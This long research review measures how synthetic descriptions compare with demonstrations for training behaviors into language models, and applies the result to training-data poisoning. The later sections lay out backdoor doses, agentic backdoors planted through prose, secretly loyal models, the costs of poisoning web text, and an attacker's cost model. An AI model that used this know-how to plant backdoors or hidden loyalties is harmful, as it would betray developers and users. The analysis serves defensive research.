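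Another test measured whether training had taught the models to act on new descriptions. The prompt contained several news articles, one of which described a preference of reward models, such as for bullet points. The model then answered a question about a different article. In the original experiment, which used a version of Claude Haiku, the tendency to follow preferences attributed to reward models, over those attributed to people such as mathematicians, grew by 11 percentage points during training. In Llama, the increase was small and the confidence intervals largely overlapped. Even in Haiku, the training documents could have caused some of the increase, and following an article in the prompt is easier than recalling one from training.

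### Descriptions that ease later training

In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) tested whether descriptions make a behavior easier to learn from demonstrations. They trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on question-and-answer pairs describing three fictional chatbots, including Pangolin and Axolotl. Axolotl answers in words that begin with vowels. The researchers checked by hand that the pairs contained no examples of the behaviors.

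They then trained these models, along with copies that had seen no descriptions, to behave like Axolotl. The training used seven rounds of 50 demonstrations, none of which named Axolotl. In the first round, between 30% and 40% of the words in each response began with a vowel, and the share rose with each round until it exceeded 90%.

The GPT-4o model with descriptions began half its words with vowels after four rounds, or 200 demonstrations. The model without descriptions took seven rounds, or 350 demonstrations, to reach the same level. Each round's demonstrations showed the behavior more strongly than the last, so the model without descriptions had seen better demonstrations as well as more of them. The difference of 150 therefore can't be converted exactly into demonstrations of equal quality. In GPT-4o mini, the descriptions made no significant difference.

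This experiment has all four cells, since the researchers also tested the models before the first round. The advantage in GPT-4o became significant only from the fourth round, so the descriptions had no detectable effect alone but a clear effect in combination, which is the pattern of a superadditive mixture. However, the descriptions were short and similar in length, and training on them made the models' later answers shorter. The comparison models had no equivalent training on unrelated text, so the shorter answers could account for some of the difference. Imran and colleagues also tested only one behavior.

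They hoped to show that the model recognized Axolotl in the demonstrations and then drew on its description. The timing supports this only in part. When asked its name, GPT-4o became more likely to answer "Axolotl" over the first two rounds, but less likely after that, apart from a brief rise in the fifth. By the sixth round it behaved much more like Axolotl but gave the name less often than before any demonstrations, so it may have forgotten the name while retaining the behavior.

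A separate test with Pangolin gave a cleaner result. GPT-4o called itself Pangolin 49% of the time with no examples in the prompt, and at least 84% of the time after one or more German answers. Demonstrations can apparently lead a model to a description it has only read in training, but the same test failed for the other two chatbots and for GPT-4o mini.

### Evidence that confirmation adds credibility

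The idea that demonstrations make descriptions more credible goes back to Berglund and colleagues (2023) and to *Implicit Meta-Learning May Lead Language Models to Trust More Reliable Sources*, by Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024). According to Imran and colleagues, both teams trained models on statements from several sources, along with examples that agreed with some sources and contradicted others. The models learned more from the sources that the examples confirmed. This shows that demonstrations can change how much a model learns from a description, but comparing two kinds of source within one mixture doesn't show whether descriptions and demonstrations together have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects.

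Meinke and Evans did a similar test when they added confirming descriptions. These increased the effect of the other descriptions by between 0.12 and 0.38 nats in the task about teachers, but made no clear difference in the task about refusals. Nguyen and colleagues found that confirmation had a much larger effect on an ideal predictor that has everything in its prompt, so the effect in training may be weak because models are poor at connecting separate documents.

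The table lists which of the four cells each experiment lacks.

| Experiment | Missing cells | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trading clerks, ambiguous examples (Baines and colleagues) | None | Superadditive with worked examples in the documents, unclear without |
| Python 4 memory rule (Baines and colleagues) | None | Superadditive |
| Cheese preferences in six models (Baines and colleagues) | None | Superadditive in about half of the comparisons |
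| Agentic misalignment (Li and colleagues) | None | Probably superadditive in Qwen2.5, unclear in Qwen3 |
| Varying the number of demonstrations (Li and colleagues) | Neither, descriptions | Both beat demonstrations alone |
| Held-out reward-model errors (Sheshadri and colleagues) | Demonstrations | Both beat descriptions alone with DPO, but not with ordinary demonstrations |
| Vowel words (Imran and colleagues) | None | Superadditive pattern in GPT-4o, no effect in GPT-4o mini |
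| Fictional chatbots (Berglund and colleagues) | Demonstrations, both | Descriptions beat no training |

### When other training comes afterwards

Most of these experiments used ordinary fine-tuning on demonstrations and tested the model immediately afterwards. In one trading-clerk experiment, Baines and colleagues replaced the ambiguous examples with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries an assignment and receives a reward for a correct answer. The tasks were still ambiguous, so following either rule earned the reward. When the model answered without written reasoning, the Charter documents raised Charter choices by only 8 points over a model without them. With ordinary demonstrations, the gain in the same model was 34 points according to the paper's text, but 20 according to its full results table.

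When the model could reason in writing, it sometimes quoted Charter phrases that it had seen only in the documents, used them to narrow down the crews, and then chose the cheapest one anyway. It could still recall the description, but the reward had not favored the described rule.

Training on unrelated material can also weaken the effect of documents. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) used documents to teach compassion for animals and found that the advantage disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction-following. OpenAI found that the effects of documents faded during reasoning training. It also found that models trained on documents about aligned AIs scored about the same in realistic chats and agentic tasks as models trained on documents about misaligned AIs. The benefit of the documents about Claude's constitution lasted through later reinforcement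 learning, so this loss isn't inevitable. But a surplus measured immediately after the demonstrations may shrink by the time the developer finishes training the model.

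## What counts as one dose: length, tokens, repetition and format

Most of the rates so far are ratios of documents to transcripts, which don't account for differences in document length. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum and colleagues usually trained a model on 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each to implant one false fact. Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems for deceptive behavior, adapted their method and in 2026 reported good results from about 9,600 documents of about 2,100 tokens each. Both sets contain about 20 million tokens, but the first has about four times as many documents.

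Suppose each set had the same effect as 100 demonstrations, an invented figure. One demonstration would then equal 400 short documents or 96 long ones, although the model was trained on the same amount of text in both cases. Apollo's researchers did not run a controlled comparison of lengths, so their results don't show that one long document has the same effect as four short ones. They think it plausible that shorter documents would work better, because the same number of tokens would cover more variety.

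### One pair of datasets in several units

The choice of unit can change the rate even more than this. In two invented training runs, Pangolin ends up answering 40% of English questions in German.

The first run uses 6,000 descriptions of 500 tokens each, mixed with 6,000 ordinary web pages. The model trains on them once, and every token counts toward the loss. Many of the descriptions are near-copies of one another, and removing the duplicates leaves 2,400 distinct statements of the behavior.

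The second run makes five passes over 200 demonstrations mixed with 800 ordinary chats. Each demonstration has 200 tokens, but only the 50 in the assistant's German reply count toward the loss. Both runs update the weights after every eight texts, and each update is one optimizer step.

| Unit (invented example) | Descriptions | Demonstrations | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items, each counted once | 6,000 | 200 | 30 |
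| Items, counted again at every pass | 6,000 | 1,000 | 6 |
| All tokens, each counted once | 3,000,000 | 40,000 | 75 |
| Trained tokens, each counted once | 3,000,000 | 10,000 | 300 |
| Trained tokens, counted again at every pass | 3,000,000 | 50,000 | 60 |
| Distinct statements or German replies | 2,400 | 200 | 12 |
| Optimizer steps, including unrelated text | 1,500 | 625 | 2.4 |
| Share of the texts in the mix | 50% | 20% | 2.5 |

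Every row correctly describes the same two runs, but the rates range from 2.4 to 300. If the researcher had packed the descriptions into 1,500 documents of 2,000 tokens each without changing the effect, the rate in the first row would have dropped from 30 to 7.5, while the three token rates would have stayed the same.

The same thing happens with real data. In the trading-clerk experiment, about 76 documents matched one clear demonstration. If the clear demonstrations were about as long as the contrary ones, somewhere between 280 and 1,100 document tokens matched one demonstration token, counting repeats.

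The best unit depends on what the number is for. Someone who has to write or publish the texts cares about the number of items. Someone who pays a model to generate them cares about the number of tokens, each counted once. Slocum and colleagues put the cost of generating their 20 million tokens at about $80 with one small commercial model and $16 with another. The cost of training depends on all the tokens the model processes, including repeats.

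Trained tokens seem the natural unit for studying how models learn, because only those tokens contribute to the loss. But counting them makes documents look inefficient simply because documents contain so much incidental text. Most tokens in a magazine article about Pangolin describe the trade fair, the visitors and the other exhibitors, while nearly every token of a German reply is German. Counting distinct statements would correct for this, but it is hard to do because somebody has to decide when two paraphrases mean the same thing.

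Brazilek and Tidmarsh compared descriptions and demonstrations that were roughly matched in number but not in tokens. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on either about 2,500 documents that linked helpful AI systems with compassion for animals, or about 2,500 chats in which an assistant gave a compassionate answer. On a test of reasoning about animal welfare, the model trained on documents scored 76.8% and the one trained on chats scored 40.4%. But the assistant's replies averaged only 74 tokens, so the chats supplied 0.19 million trained tokens and the documents 5.12 million, or 27 times as many. (Elsewhere the paper gives the documents as 3 million tokens, which would make it 16 times.) The experiment tested only one dose of each, so it doesn't show whether a model trained on 27 times as many chats would have outscored the one trained on documents. Brazilek and Tidmarsh list the difference in tokens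 among the reasons they can't attribute the result to the type of data alone.

### More documents or more varied ones

Slocum and colleagues trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents, which gives a rough dose-response curve for beliefs, though not for behaviors. Belief in the false fact typically appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. For the more plausible facts, 10,000 documents were enough to produce strong belief on direct questions. More documents continued to strengthen belief in blatantly false claims, such as a different law of gravity.

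The standard 40,000 documents may therefore be several times more than it takes to teach a model a plausible fact, which is another reason to doubt AuditBench's ratio of 13 to one.

In another series they kept the total at 40,000 and changed only how varied the documents were, by generating them from more or fewer distinct prompts. At the lowest setting, the documents were just paraphrases of one summary of the fact. Variety hardly mattered when they asked the model about the fact directly, but varied documents did much better when the model had to use the fact in a task or reason about its consequences. Producing a behavior is more like using a fact, because Pangolin has to answer in its language rather than say which language it speaks. The finding also agrees with the earlier GPT-3 experiment, in which paraphrases worked better than identical copies.

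Document generators tend to produce less variety than the number of documents suggests. Apollo's researchers found the name "Sarah Chen" 439,000 times in their synthetic data. Invented names are harmless, but a generator that keeps reusing one may well be reusing scenes and arguments too. The researchers started giving the generator a list of names and phrases to avoid, and had some success adding random names to the prompt.

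Different kinds of descriptive text have different effects, even with the same number of tokens. Slocum and colleagues compared documents written as news articles, textbooks and so on with plain explanatory passages that reinforced the same fact. The plain passages were shorter, so the researchers generated more of them to equalize the tokens, but the documents still worked better. When a model revised low-quality documents to state the fact more directly and to be consistent with one another, belief in the fact rose substantially. Making the documents more realistic did little.

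It is still unclear whether long documents work better than short ones with the same total number of tokens. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) reports an advantage for very long synthetic texts in pretraining, both for predicting short texts (a median of 304 tokens) and for predicting long ones. This result concerns text prediction in general, so it is only weak evidence of how longer descriptions would affect how well a model learns a behavior.

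### Reading the same text again

A developer can double a dose by writing new texts or by training the model on the old ones a second time. If repeating old texts works as well as adding new ones, the number of distinct texts is a poor measure of the dose.

Repeating descriptions seems to work up to a point. Slocum and colleagues trained on fewer distinct documents for the same number of optimizer steps, so the model saw each one more often. For plausible facts, they could cut the number of documents substantially without weakening the belief. For one blatantly false fact, going from 40,000 documents read once to 2,000 read about twenty times lowered belief from 80% to 50%.

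Apollo's researchers made a similar comparison, spending a fixed budget of about 20.5 million tokens on one, three, five or seven passes. In several of their experiments, three passes gave the best recall and the largest change in behavior. This preferred setting uses about 3,200 distinct documents, compared with 9,600 for a single pass. It would therefore cut an exchange rate based on distinct documents by at least a factor of three, although the model processes the same amount of text.

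Repetition can matter even more for demonstrations. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues trained models on worked solutions with long written reasoning, one per optimizer step, and compared runs with equal numbers of steps (*Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, 2026). The table shows the average accuracy of Olmo3-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, after 51,200 steps, across two sets of competition mathematics questions and one set of graduate-level science questions.

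| Distinct demonstrations | Passes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 51,200 | 1 | 17.2% |
| 12,800 | 4 | 27.6% |
| 3,200 | 16 | 38.5% |
| 400 | 128 | 38.4% |

A researcher who counted distinct demonstrations would conclude from the first and last rows that fewer demonstrations are better. Repetition helped partly because models trained for a single pass finished only 24% of their answers, compared with 89% after 32 passes, and an unfinished answer can't be correct. Short German replies would rarely go unfinished, so the gain from repetition could be much smaller for Pangolin. Too many passes can also hurt performance. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model peaked at 29% after eight passes and fell to 12% after 128.

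*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion, that fresh examples are better than more passes. Both results can be true, because Kopiczko and colleagues held the number of optimizer steps fixed, while this study held the number of passes fixed, so its runs with more examples also had more steps. The study also found that going from one pass to four lowered scores on a test of following instructions in ten of twelve comparisons, by 0.15 on average on a scale from 0 to 1.

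The number of passes a model can take before repetition stops helping varies widely. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) puts the limit at 64 for its fine-tuning texts. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) shows that this limit depends on the batch size, the number of texts the model processes per step. With larger batches, repeated text keeps up with fresh text for more passes but fewer steps, so neither "four passes" nor "5,000 steps" is a fixed dose.

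The effect of a dose also depends on how many weights training can change. Slocum and colleagues, like Apollo, train with LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and adjusts a small set of added ones. When they shrank that set to the minimum, one pass through the same 40,000 documents had a much weaker effect, but ten passes restored the full effect. An exchange rate between descriptions and demonstrations therefore has to come from runs that use the same LoRA settings for both.

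### The rest of the mix

Training sets usually include unrelated text, and the amount affects what the model does with the rest. Slocum and colleagues added 40,000 ordinary web pages to their 40,000 synthetic documents. They also put a marker at the start of each synthetic document and excluded the marker from the loss, so that the model could learn to connect the new information with the marker instead of bringing it up everywhere. With these steps, the model mentioned the implanted fact much less in answers to only distantly related questions, and the belief was about as strong as without them.

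Apollo's researchers wanted the implanted information to come up more readily, because their models could recite it but didn't use it when working on a task. They therefore dropped the marker and, in some experiments, the web pages as well.

This makes the exchange rate depend on where the behavior should appear. Leaving out the web pages and the marker would probably make descriptions of Pangolin more effective, which lowers the rate, but the model might also answer in German when it isn't playing Pangolin. A researcher who counts only Pangolin's German answers would miss this side effect. The simplest precaution is to give descriptions and demonstrations the same share of the mix, with the same unrelated text, and to test the model outside the role too.

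### Articles against questions and answers

The largest study of format holds the amount of text constant. Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025), in *From Style to Facts*, started from two experiments with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. In one, they trained the model separately on each of ten tones, such as sarcastic or melancholic, using 500 to 700 chats per tone. Another model matched the answers to the right tones 96.3% of the time. In the other experiment, they trained Gemini on 259 Wikipedia articles about sports and weather in 2024, and it answered only 11% of questions about them correctly.

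The 85-point gap between demonstrations and descriptions may partly reflect other differences between the two tests. A tone is very little information, while the articles contained hundreds of facts, many of them numbers. The tone test also looked just like the training chats, while the exam questions looked nothing like Wikipedia. Zhao and colleagues therefore varied these features separately in nearly 700 models and tested each model in six ways.

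In the main comparison, a model learned 20 invented facts about one person, animal, company or other subject. Every dataset had about 200,000 characters, in one of five formats:

| Format | Items in 200,000 characters |
|---|---|
| Direct questions and answers | 777 |
| Questions to the assistant in the role of the subject | 677 |
| Conversations over several turns | 430 |
| Problems whose solution uses the fact | 340 |
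| Wikipedia-style articles | 100 |

Articles were among the least effective formats. Direct questions and answers were among the best on everything except reasoning problems, and they beat articles even when the test was to fill in a blank in an article. Zhao and colleagues kept only test questions that a model could answer when it had the facts in its prompt, so the questions were not unfairly hard.

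Articles taught the model less than question-and-answer pairs of the same total length. The result per item is unknown, because each article was as long as almost eight pairs. If, hypothetically, 100 articles had taught the model as much as 300 pairs, articles would have taught less than pairs per character but three times as much per item.

The study is also less relevant to behaviors than the gap between tone and Wikipedia suggests, because it mostly compares two formats for descriptions, as the earlier comparisons that used false facts did. The datasets were small, at roughly 50,000 tokens by the usual rule of four characters per token, and the models trained on them 100 times. Zhao and colleagues warn that training on much more text could follow different trends. *Believe It or Not* used about 400 times as much text for its single fact and found that documents did as well as chats. Perhaps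 articles need a large dose before they work as well as chats. If so, the exchange rate would be high for small effects and fall for larger ones, the reverse of the earlier invented curves.

They also found that accuracy fell as the number of facts rose from 20 to 4,000, even though each fact still had 10,000 characters. A dose that works for one behavior might therefore not be enough for each of fourteen taught at once.

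### Differences that bias the comparison

Even after a researcher has chosen a unit and equalized the passes, the batch size and the mix, the description and demonstration datasets can differ in ways unrelated to whether they describe the behavior or show it.

Researchers usually test a behavior in a chat. Demonstrations are also chats, and this resemblance to the test makes them look stronger and the exchange rate too high. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, models tended to do best when the test had the same format as the training data. Documents can also gain from resembling the test, which would make the rate too low. Apollo's researchers saw big improvements when they wrote documents about the kind of task in the test. The most effective change they found for recall was to paste the test prompts in front of the documents, although this made some models write like web pages instead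 of assistants.

One control is to add tests that resemble neither dataset, which for Pangolin might be an out-of-office email or the comments in a computer program. Another is to put the documents into chats, so that a user asks for a magazine article about Pangolin and the assistant writes it. The text is still a description but has the format of the demonstrations. This may not remove the whole difference, since the sample article that Zhao and colleagues print is already an assistant's answer to a user.

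**Quoted dialogue.** Documents that quote Pangolin's German answers are partly demonstrations, which makes descriptions look stronger and the rate too low. The worked examples in the Charter documents had this effect. A program that detects German can find Pangolin's quotations, but another model or a person has to look for quoted flattery or self-promotion. Deleting the quotations would shorten the documents, so the researcher should replace them with the same amount of plain description. The researcher should also check the transcripts, because an assistant that explains in German that it always answers in German is both describing and demonstrating the behavior, which raises the rate.

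**A system prompt that states the rule.** The easiest way to produce demonstrations is to tell a model, in the instructions that precede the chat, to answer every question in German. If the instructions stay in the training data, the effect depends on how the researcher trains and tests:

- If the loss excludes the instructions and the test omits them, the rate comes out too low. The model already answers in German when told to, so the transcripts teach it little about what to do when nobody tells it, and more of them seem necessary.
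- If the loss includes the instructions, every transcript also contains a description, and the rate comes out too high.
- If the instructions are present in the test of the demonstration-trained model only, the rate is again too high, because that model can just read the rule.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) offers some evidence on the first case, with documents in place of transcripts. Its models trained on 200 to 500 documents per fact, each preceded by instructions that stated the fact and did not count toward the loss. The models believed the facts more strongly than models that were only prompted, but abandoned them more easily under pressure in conversation than models trained with ordinary SDF. The ordinary SDF models trained on 10,000 documents, however, so either the instructions or the smaller number of documents could explain the difference. A simple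 control is to delete the instructions before training, as Kutasov and colleagues did with their request to think carefully about ethics, and to leave them out of every test.

The rate comes out too high if a better model writes the demonstrations, because they look stronger, as may have happened in AuditBench. It comes out too low if the better model writes the documents instead. Brazilek and Tidmarsh had three models write documents from the same templates, and the scores after training were 46.7% with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 38.4% with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 37.3% with Grok-4-Fast. On the earlier invented curve for descriptions, going from 37% to 47% takes about two-thirds more documents. Each score comes from a single training run, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite also graded the answers, so it may have favored those in its own style.

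The effect of demonstrations also depends on which model wrote them. When Kopiczko and colleagues trained Olmo3-7B for 16 passes on 1,600 solutions, it reached 35.5% if an 8-billion-parameter model had written the solutions and 20.8% if a 0.6-billion-parameter model had.

As a control, one model can write both datasets from the same specification, with the same amount of revision. But that model might be good at playing Pangolin and poor at writing magazine articles. Repeating the comparison with a second model as the writer would show how much the rate depends on the writer. A third model should grade the results.

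**Damage to the chat format.** Training a finished assistant on raw documents can make it a worse assistant. Apollo's researchers found that some models failed to stop after a good answer and added random words or something like a web page. This affected between 2% and 10% of responses from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. If a grader marks such answers as failures, descriptions look weaker than they are, and the estimated number of descriptions per demonstration is too high.

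Giving both models the same ordinary chats before the test would repair the damage, but it could also remove the effect the researcher wants to measure. In the animal-welfare experiment, 2,500 ordinary examples cut the documents' lead over the chats from 36 points to 6. A safer control is to mix the ordinary chats into both datasets from the start and report separately how many answers were unreadable.

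## How estimates of an attacker's cost depend on the answer

To estimate the cost of poisoning a language model, a security analyst needs to know how many poisoned texts the attack takes. The best-known figure is 250 documents, which Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. Those documents were demonstrations of a very simple behavior. An analyst who applies the figure to descriptions is assuming that one description has the same effect as one demonstration. Applying it to a complex behavior assumes that complexity doesn't increase the number of documents needed.

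### What the figure of 250 measures

Souly and colleagues studied backdoors, hidden behaviors that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. They pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

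The attack's success depended much more on the number of documents than on their share of the training data. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one, yet the attack worked at both sizes. Three runs of each configuration gave similar results.

These documents are demonstrations because they contain the gibberish itself. A description would state in ordinary prose that the model produces gibberish. Souly and colleagues did not test descriptions. The behavior is also easy for the model to produce, since almost any string of random tokens counts as a success.

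Another of their experiments is similar to Pangolin. They trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and plotted its success against the number of poisoned examples it had seen. This plot is a dose-response curve for demonstrations, but no matching curve exists for documents that say the model switches to German.

Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviors need more data. They also did not test whether the backdoors from pretraining would survive the training that turns a model into an assistant, although further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that their result does not prove that 250 documents could make a frontier model follow a complex policy for stealing data.

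### Descriptions and demonstrations of the same attack

One direct comparison suggests that using 250 as the number of descriptions could overstate an attacker's cost. It comes from *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* by Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that studied documents about reward hacking. They pretrained models on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% was poison. For some models, the poison was chat transcripts in which an assistant responds to a cue with a fixed harmful command. For others, it was ordinary prose stating that the cue calls for the command. Every model then went through the same clean training to become an agent that operates a computer.

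The experiment used two cues and counted a prompt as a success for the attacker if the agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts. In the largest model, which had 4 billion parameters, descriptions of the first cue succeeded on 92.7% of prompts and demonstrations on 3.2%. For the second cue, descriptions succeeded on 10.5% and demonstrations on 0.0%.

If adding descriptions never weakens the effect, descriptions would need no more tokens than demonstrations to match the demonstrations' 3.2%, and probably far fewer. But the experiment doesn't show how many descriptions equal one demonstration. Hu and colleagues tested only one amount of demonstrations and did not mix them with descriptions. They tried smaller amounts of description only for the second cue, with one run at each amount. About 2,500 documents gave 1.4%, while 20 times as many gave 0.8%, a reversal they attribute to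 noise.

The distinction between describing and demonstrating is also weak here. The harmful command is a fixed string, so a document that states the rule has to quote the command and is partly a demonstration. The documents also varied more than the transcripts, with 50 styles instead of 20. The 92.7% figure is for 32 attempts, so the success rate per attempt could be as low as 8%.

Hu and colleagues suggest that descriptions lose less of their effect than demonstrations during later training, because clean chats overwrite a learned pattern of response but don't correct a stated fact. If that is right, an attacker could need far fewer descriptions to match one demonstration when the effect is measured at the end of training rather than right after training on the poisoned data. Earlier experiments on documents don't settle this, because the documents' effects sometimes lasted and sometimes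 faded.

### From a fixed response to a secret loyalty

*ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), from the research organization Forethought, addresses a far more complex behavior, secret loyalty. A secretly loyal model covertly advances the interests of a person or group, either all the time or only after it receives a password. The attacker could be a foreign government, an employee of the AI company, a misaligned AI system, or several of these together. Forethought expects such attacks to become potentially catastrophic once AI systems match human experts at AI research, because a secretly loyal model could then pass its loyalty on to its successors.

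An attacker planting a secret loyalty specifies only a goal, not the trigger and response that define an ordinary backdoor. The model has to recognize an opportunity, judge the risk of detection and choose an action that serves the goal, in situations the attacker never foresaw. Demonstrations would have to cover many situations, and each would still fit several rules, as the library transcripts fit several rules about German. This is a reason to expect a secret loyalty to take far more than 250 demonstrations.

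A capable model already contains information about what a major government or company wants and how a covert supporter would behave. Training might only have to connect this information to the model's own behavior. Descriptions could have an advantage over demonstrations here, because a sentence can name the goal without listing every situation where it applies. They could also fail in a familiar way, producing a model that can state the loyalty but doesn't act on it. *AI Integrity* (2026) says it is unclear whether poisoning pretraining data can instill a sophisticated loyalty at all.

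The number of descriptions that equal one demonstration could therefore be high for a fixed response and low for a goal, or the reverse. Neither the 250 documents nor the comparison by Hu and colleagues shows which, since both concern fixed or nearly fixed outputs.

### What it costs to get one item into training

Before Souly and colleagues' work, researchers usually stated the dose as a percentage of the training data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of 100 billion tokens, or 100 million tokens, for each of four behaviors: producing gibberish, repeating the prompt, complying with harmful requests, and favoring a chosen product or false fact. All the poison was written as chats, so these doses also consisted of demonstrations. Every behavior except compliance with harmful requests was still measurable after the models had been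 trained as assistants.

Gibberish persisted even at 0.001% of the training data, or 1 million tokens. This roughly matches the later study by Souly and colleagues, in which 420,000 tokens were enough and about 168,000 were not. But applying the percentage to their 13-billion-parameter model, which was trained on 260 billion tokens, would have given an estimate of 2.6 million tokens, about six times what they needed.

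Neither study established what it costs to get poison into a training set. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) had already calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of either of two large datasets of captioned images. For the smaller dataset, with about 400 million images, that is 40,000 images at about 0.15 cents each.

The attacker could have replaced the images but not their captions, so this was never the price of a description or a demonstration of a chatbot's behavior. The price is also out of date, because six of the ten datasets that Carlini and colleagues studied adopted integrity checks after they warned the maintainers. These checks reveal whether an item has changed since the maintainers listed it.

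For text, the most detailed estimate comes from Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They simulated how much of the text that outsiders add to other people's web pages would survive collection and filtering. By their estimate, about 0.13% of attempts would reach the training data, so an attacker would need about 770 attempts to place one item and about 190,000 to place 250. *AI Integrity* calls this kind of attack "spray and pray" because the attacker can't control which items get through.

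The chance that an attacker's text reaches the model also depends on the type of text. Some developers have a model rewrite web text before they train on it. When Graf and colleagues tested this step, it removed gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of the claims meant to change a model's beliefs. A developer who rewrote all the training text would therefore block the attack that needed only 250 documents, but would raise the cost of each surviving claim by only about half.

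An attacker who gets text into the training data may still not achieve a lasting effect, and the evidence conflicts on how model size matters. Graf and colleagues found that their largest models, with 709 million parameters or more, kept less than 15% of the poison's effect after instruction training, while the smallest kept about 40%. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, the success rate for descriptions of the first cue rose from 13% to 52% to 93% as model size increased. The first study measured preferences between companies and the second measured a fixed command, so the effect of size may depend on the behavior.

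### The cost model

The simplest estimate of an attacker's cost is

cost = items needed × cost per item that reaches training

The cost per item that reaches training is the cost of one attempt divided by its chance of success. If m(x) demonstrations or n(x) descriptions produce the effect x, and c_m and c_n are their costs per item, the two routes cost m(x) × c_m and n(x) × c_n. Descriptions are the cheaper route when

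c_m / c_n > n(x) / m(x) = R(x)

In words, the attacker should prefer descriptions when a demonstration costs more, relative to a description, than it is worth in training.

On the earlier invented curves, reaching 40% German answers takes 200 demonstrations or 6,000 descriptions, an exchange rate of 30 descriptions per demonstration. If a description costs one unit and a demonstration costs 30, either method costs 6,000 units. Demonstrations are cheaper only if each one costs less than 30 units.

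Mixing the two kinds of data can lower the cost if they are superadditive. Suppose a half-and-half mixture, in which each kind supplies the same fraction of its full dose, has a combination index of 0.5. It needs a quarter of each full dose, or 50 demonstrations and 1,500 descriptions. At 30 units per demonstration and 1 per description, the mixture costs 3,000 units, half as much as either kind alone.

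| Price of a demonstration, in descriptions (invented) | Demonstrations alone | Descriptions alone | Half-and-half mixture, index 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,000 | 6,000 | 1,750 |
| 10 | 2,000 | 6,000 | 2,000 |
| 30 | 6,000 | 6,000 | 3,000 |
| 90 | 18,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| 150 | 30,000 | 6,000 | 9,000 |

This mixture is the cheapest option only when a demonstration costs between 10 and 90 times as much as a description. Outside that range, the attacker spends less by using one kind of data alone, despite the superadditivity. Under Loewe additivity, with an index of 1, a half-and-half mixture costs the average of using only descriptions and using only demonstrations, so it can never be cheaper than both.

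Which method is cheaper also depends on how large an effect the attacker wants, because the exchange rate changes with the effect. At the same price of 30, reaching 20% costs 2,250 units with demonstrations and 2,000 with descriptions. Reaching 70% costs 21,000 units with demonstrations and 42,000 with descriptions. Descriptions alone can't reach 80%, however many are used.

An error in the exchange rate causes a proportional error in the estimated cost of using descriptions. If an analyst assumes a rate of 30 descriptions per demonstration and the true rate is 3, she will estimate a cost of 6,000 units when the actual cost is 600. If a demonstration costs between 3 and 30 times as much as a description, she would also expect the attacker to use demonstrations when a well-informed attacker would use descriptions.

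### When access matters more than volume

Such calculations may miss the main obstacle. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study of 250 documents, argues in a post defending the decision to publish that attackers were already "primarily limited not by the exact number of examples" but by the difficulty of getting any chosen material into the training data. The company notes that an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could simply make the page longer.

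The cost model can account for access by adding a fixed cost to each route. Suppose, with invented figures, that access to a fine-tuning set costs 50,000 units, access to a source of pretraining text costs 5,000, and each item then costs one unit. Two hundred demonstrations would cost 50,200 units in total, and 6,000 descriptions would cost 11,000. Descriptions would remain cheaper at any exchange rate below 226 descriptions per demonstration, so measuring the rate more precisely would hardly help the analyst.

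The exchange rate between descriptions and demonstrations also can't affect the choice of route when an attacker can insert only one kind of data. The analyst then needs only the dose-response curve for that kind. If the attacker can insert unlimited amounts of both, as in some of the exercises Forethought proposes, only the maximum effect each kind can have matters.

But access is often a matter of degree. If each item has a small, separate chance of reaching the training data, as Graf and colleagues estimate for web text, an attacker who needs 30 times as many items must make 30 times as many attempts. Needing more items also makes the attack harder if each one adds to the risk of detection.

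The example of the longer page also holds only if one long text has the same effect as many short ones. A model usually learns to use a fact better from varied documents than from repetitive ones. Souly and colleagues also found that an attack required more poisoned examples when each training batch contained more of them. They suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate weight updates. If so, making documents longer is an imperfect substitute for adding more of them.

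### What defenders would change

The exchange rate between descriptions and demonstrations directly affects how much suspicious material of each type developers can let through their training data filters. Suppose 10,000 demonstrations and 10,000 descriptions of an unwanted behavior are about to enter the training data, and the developer wants to keep the effect below 40%. The invented curves then give the share of each type that the filters must catch.

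| What the developer assumes (invented) | Demonstrations to catch | Descriptions to catch |
|---|---|---|
| Only one type will arrive | over 98% | over 40% |
| Both will arrive, with index 1 | over 99% | over 70% |
| Both will arrive, with index 0.5 | over 99.5% | over 85% |

In the last two rows, the developer divides the permitted dose equally between the types. If the exchange rate were 3 instead of 30, the filter in the first row would have to catch over 94% of descriptions. That would be difficult, because descriptions can look like ordinary text. Hu and colleagues argue that prose stating a rule has fewer features a filter can recognize than a transcript does. A stricter filter would also remove more harmless writing about AI.

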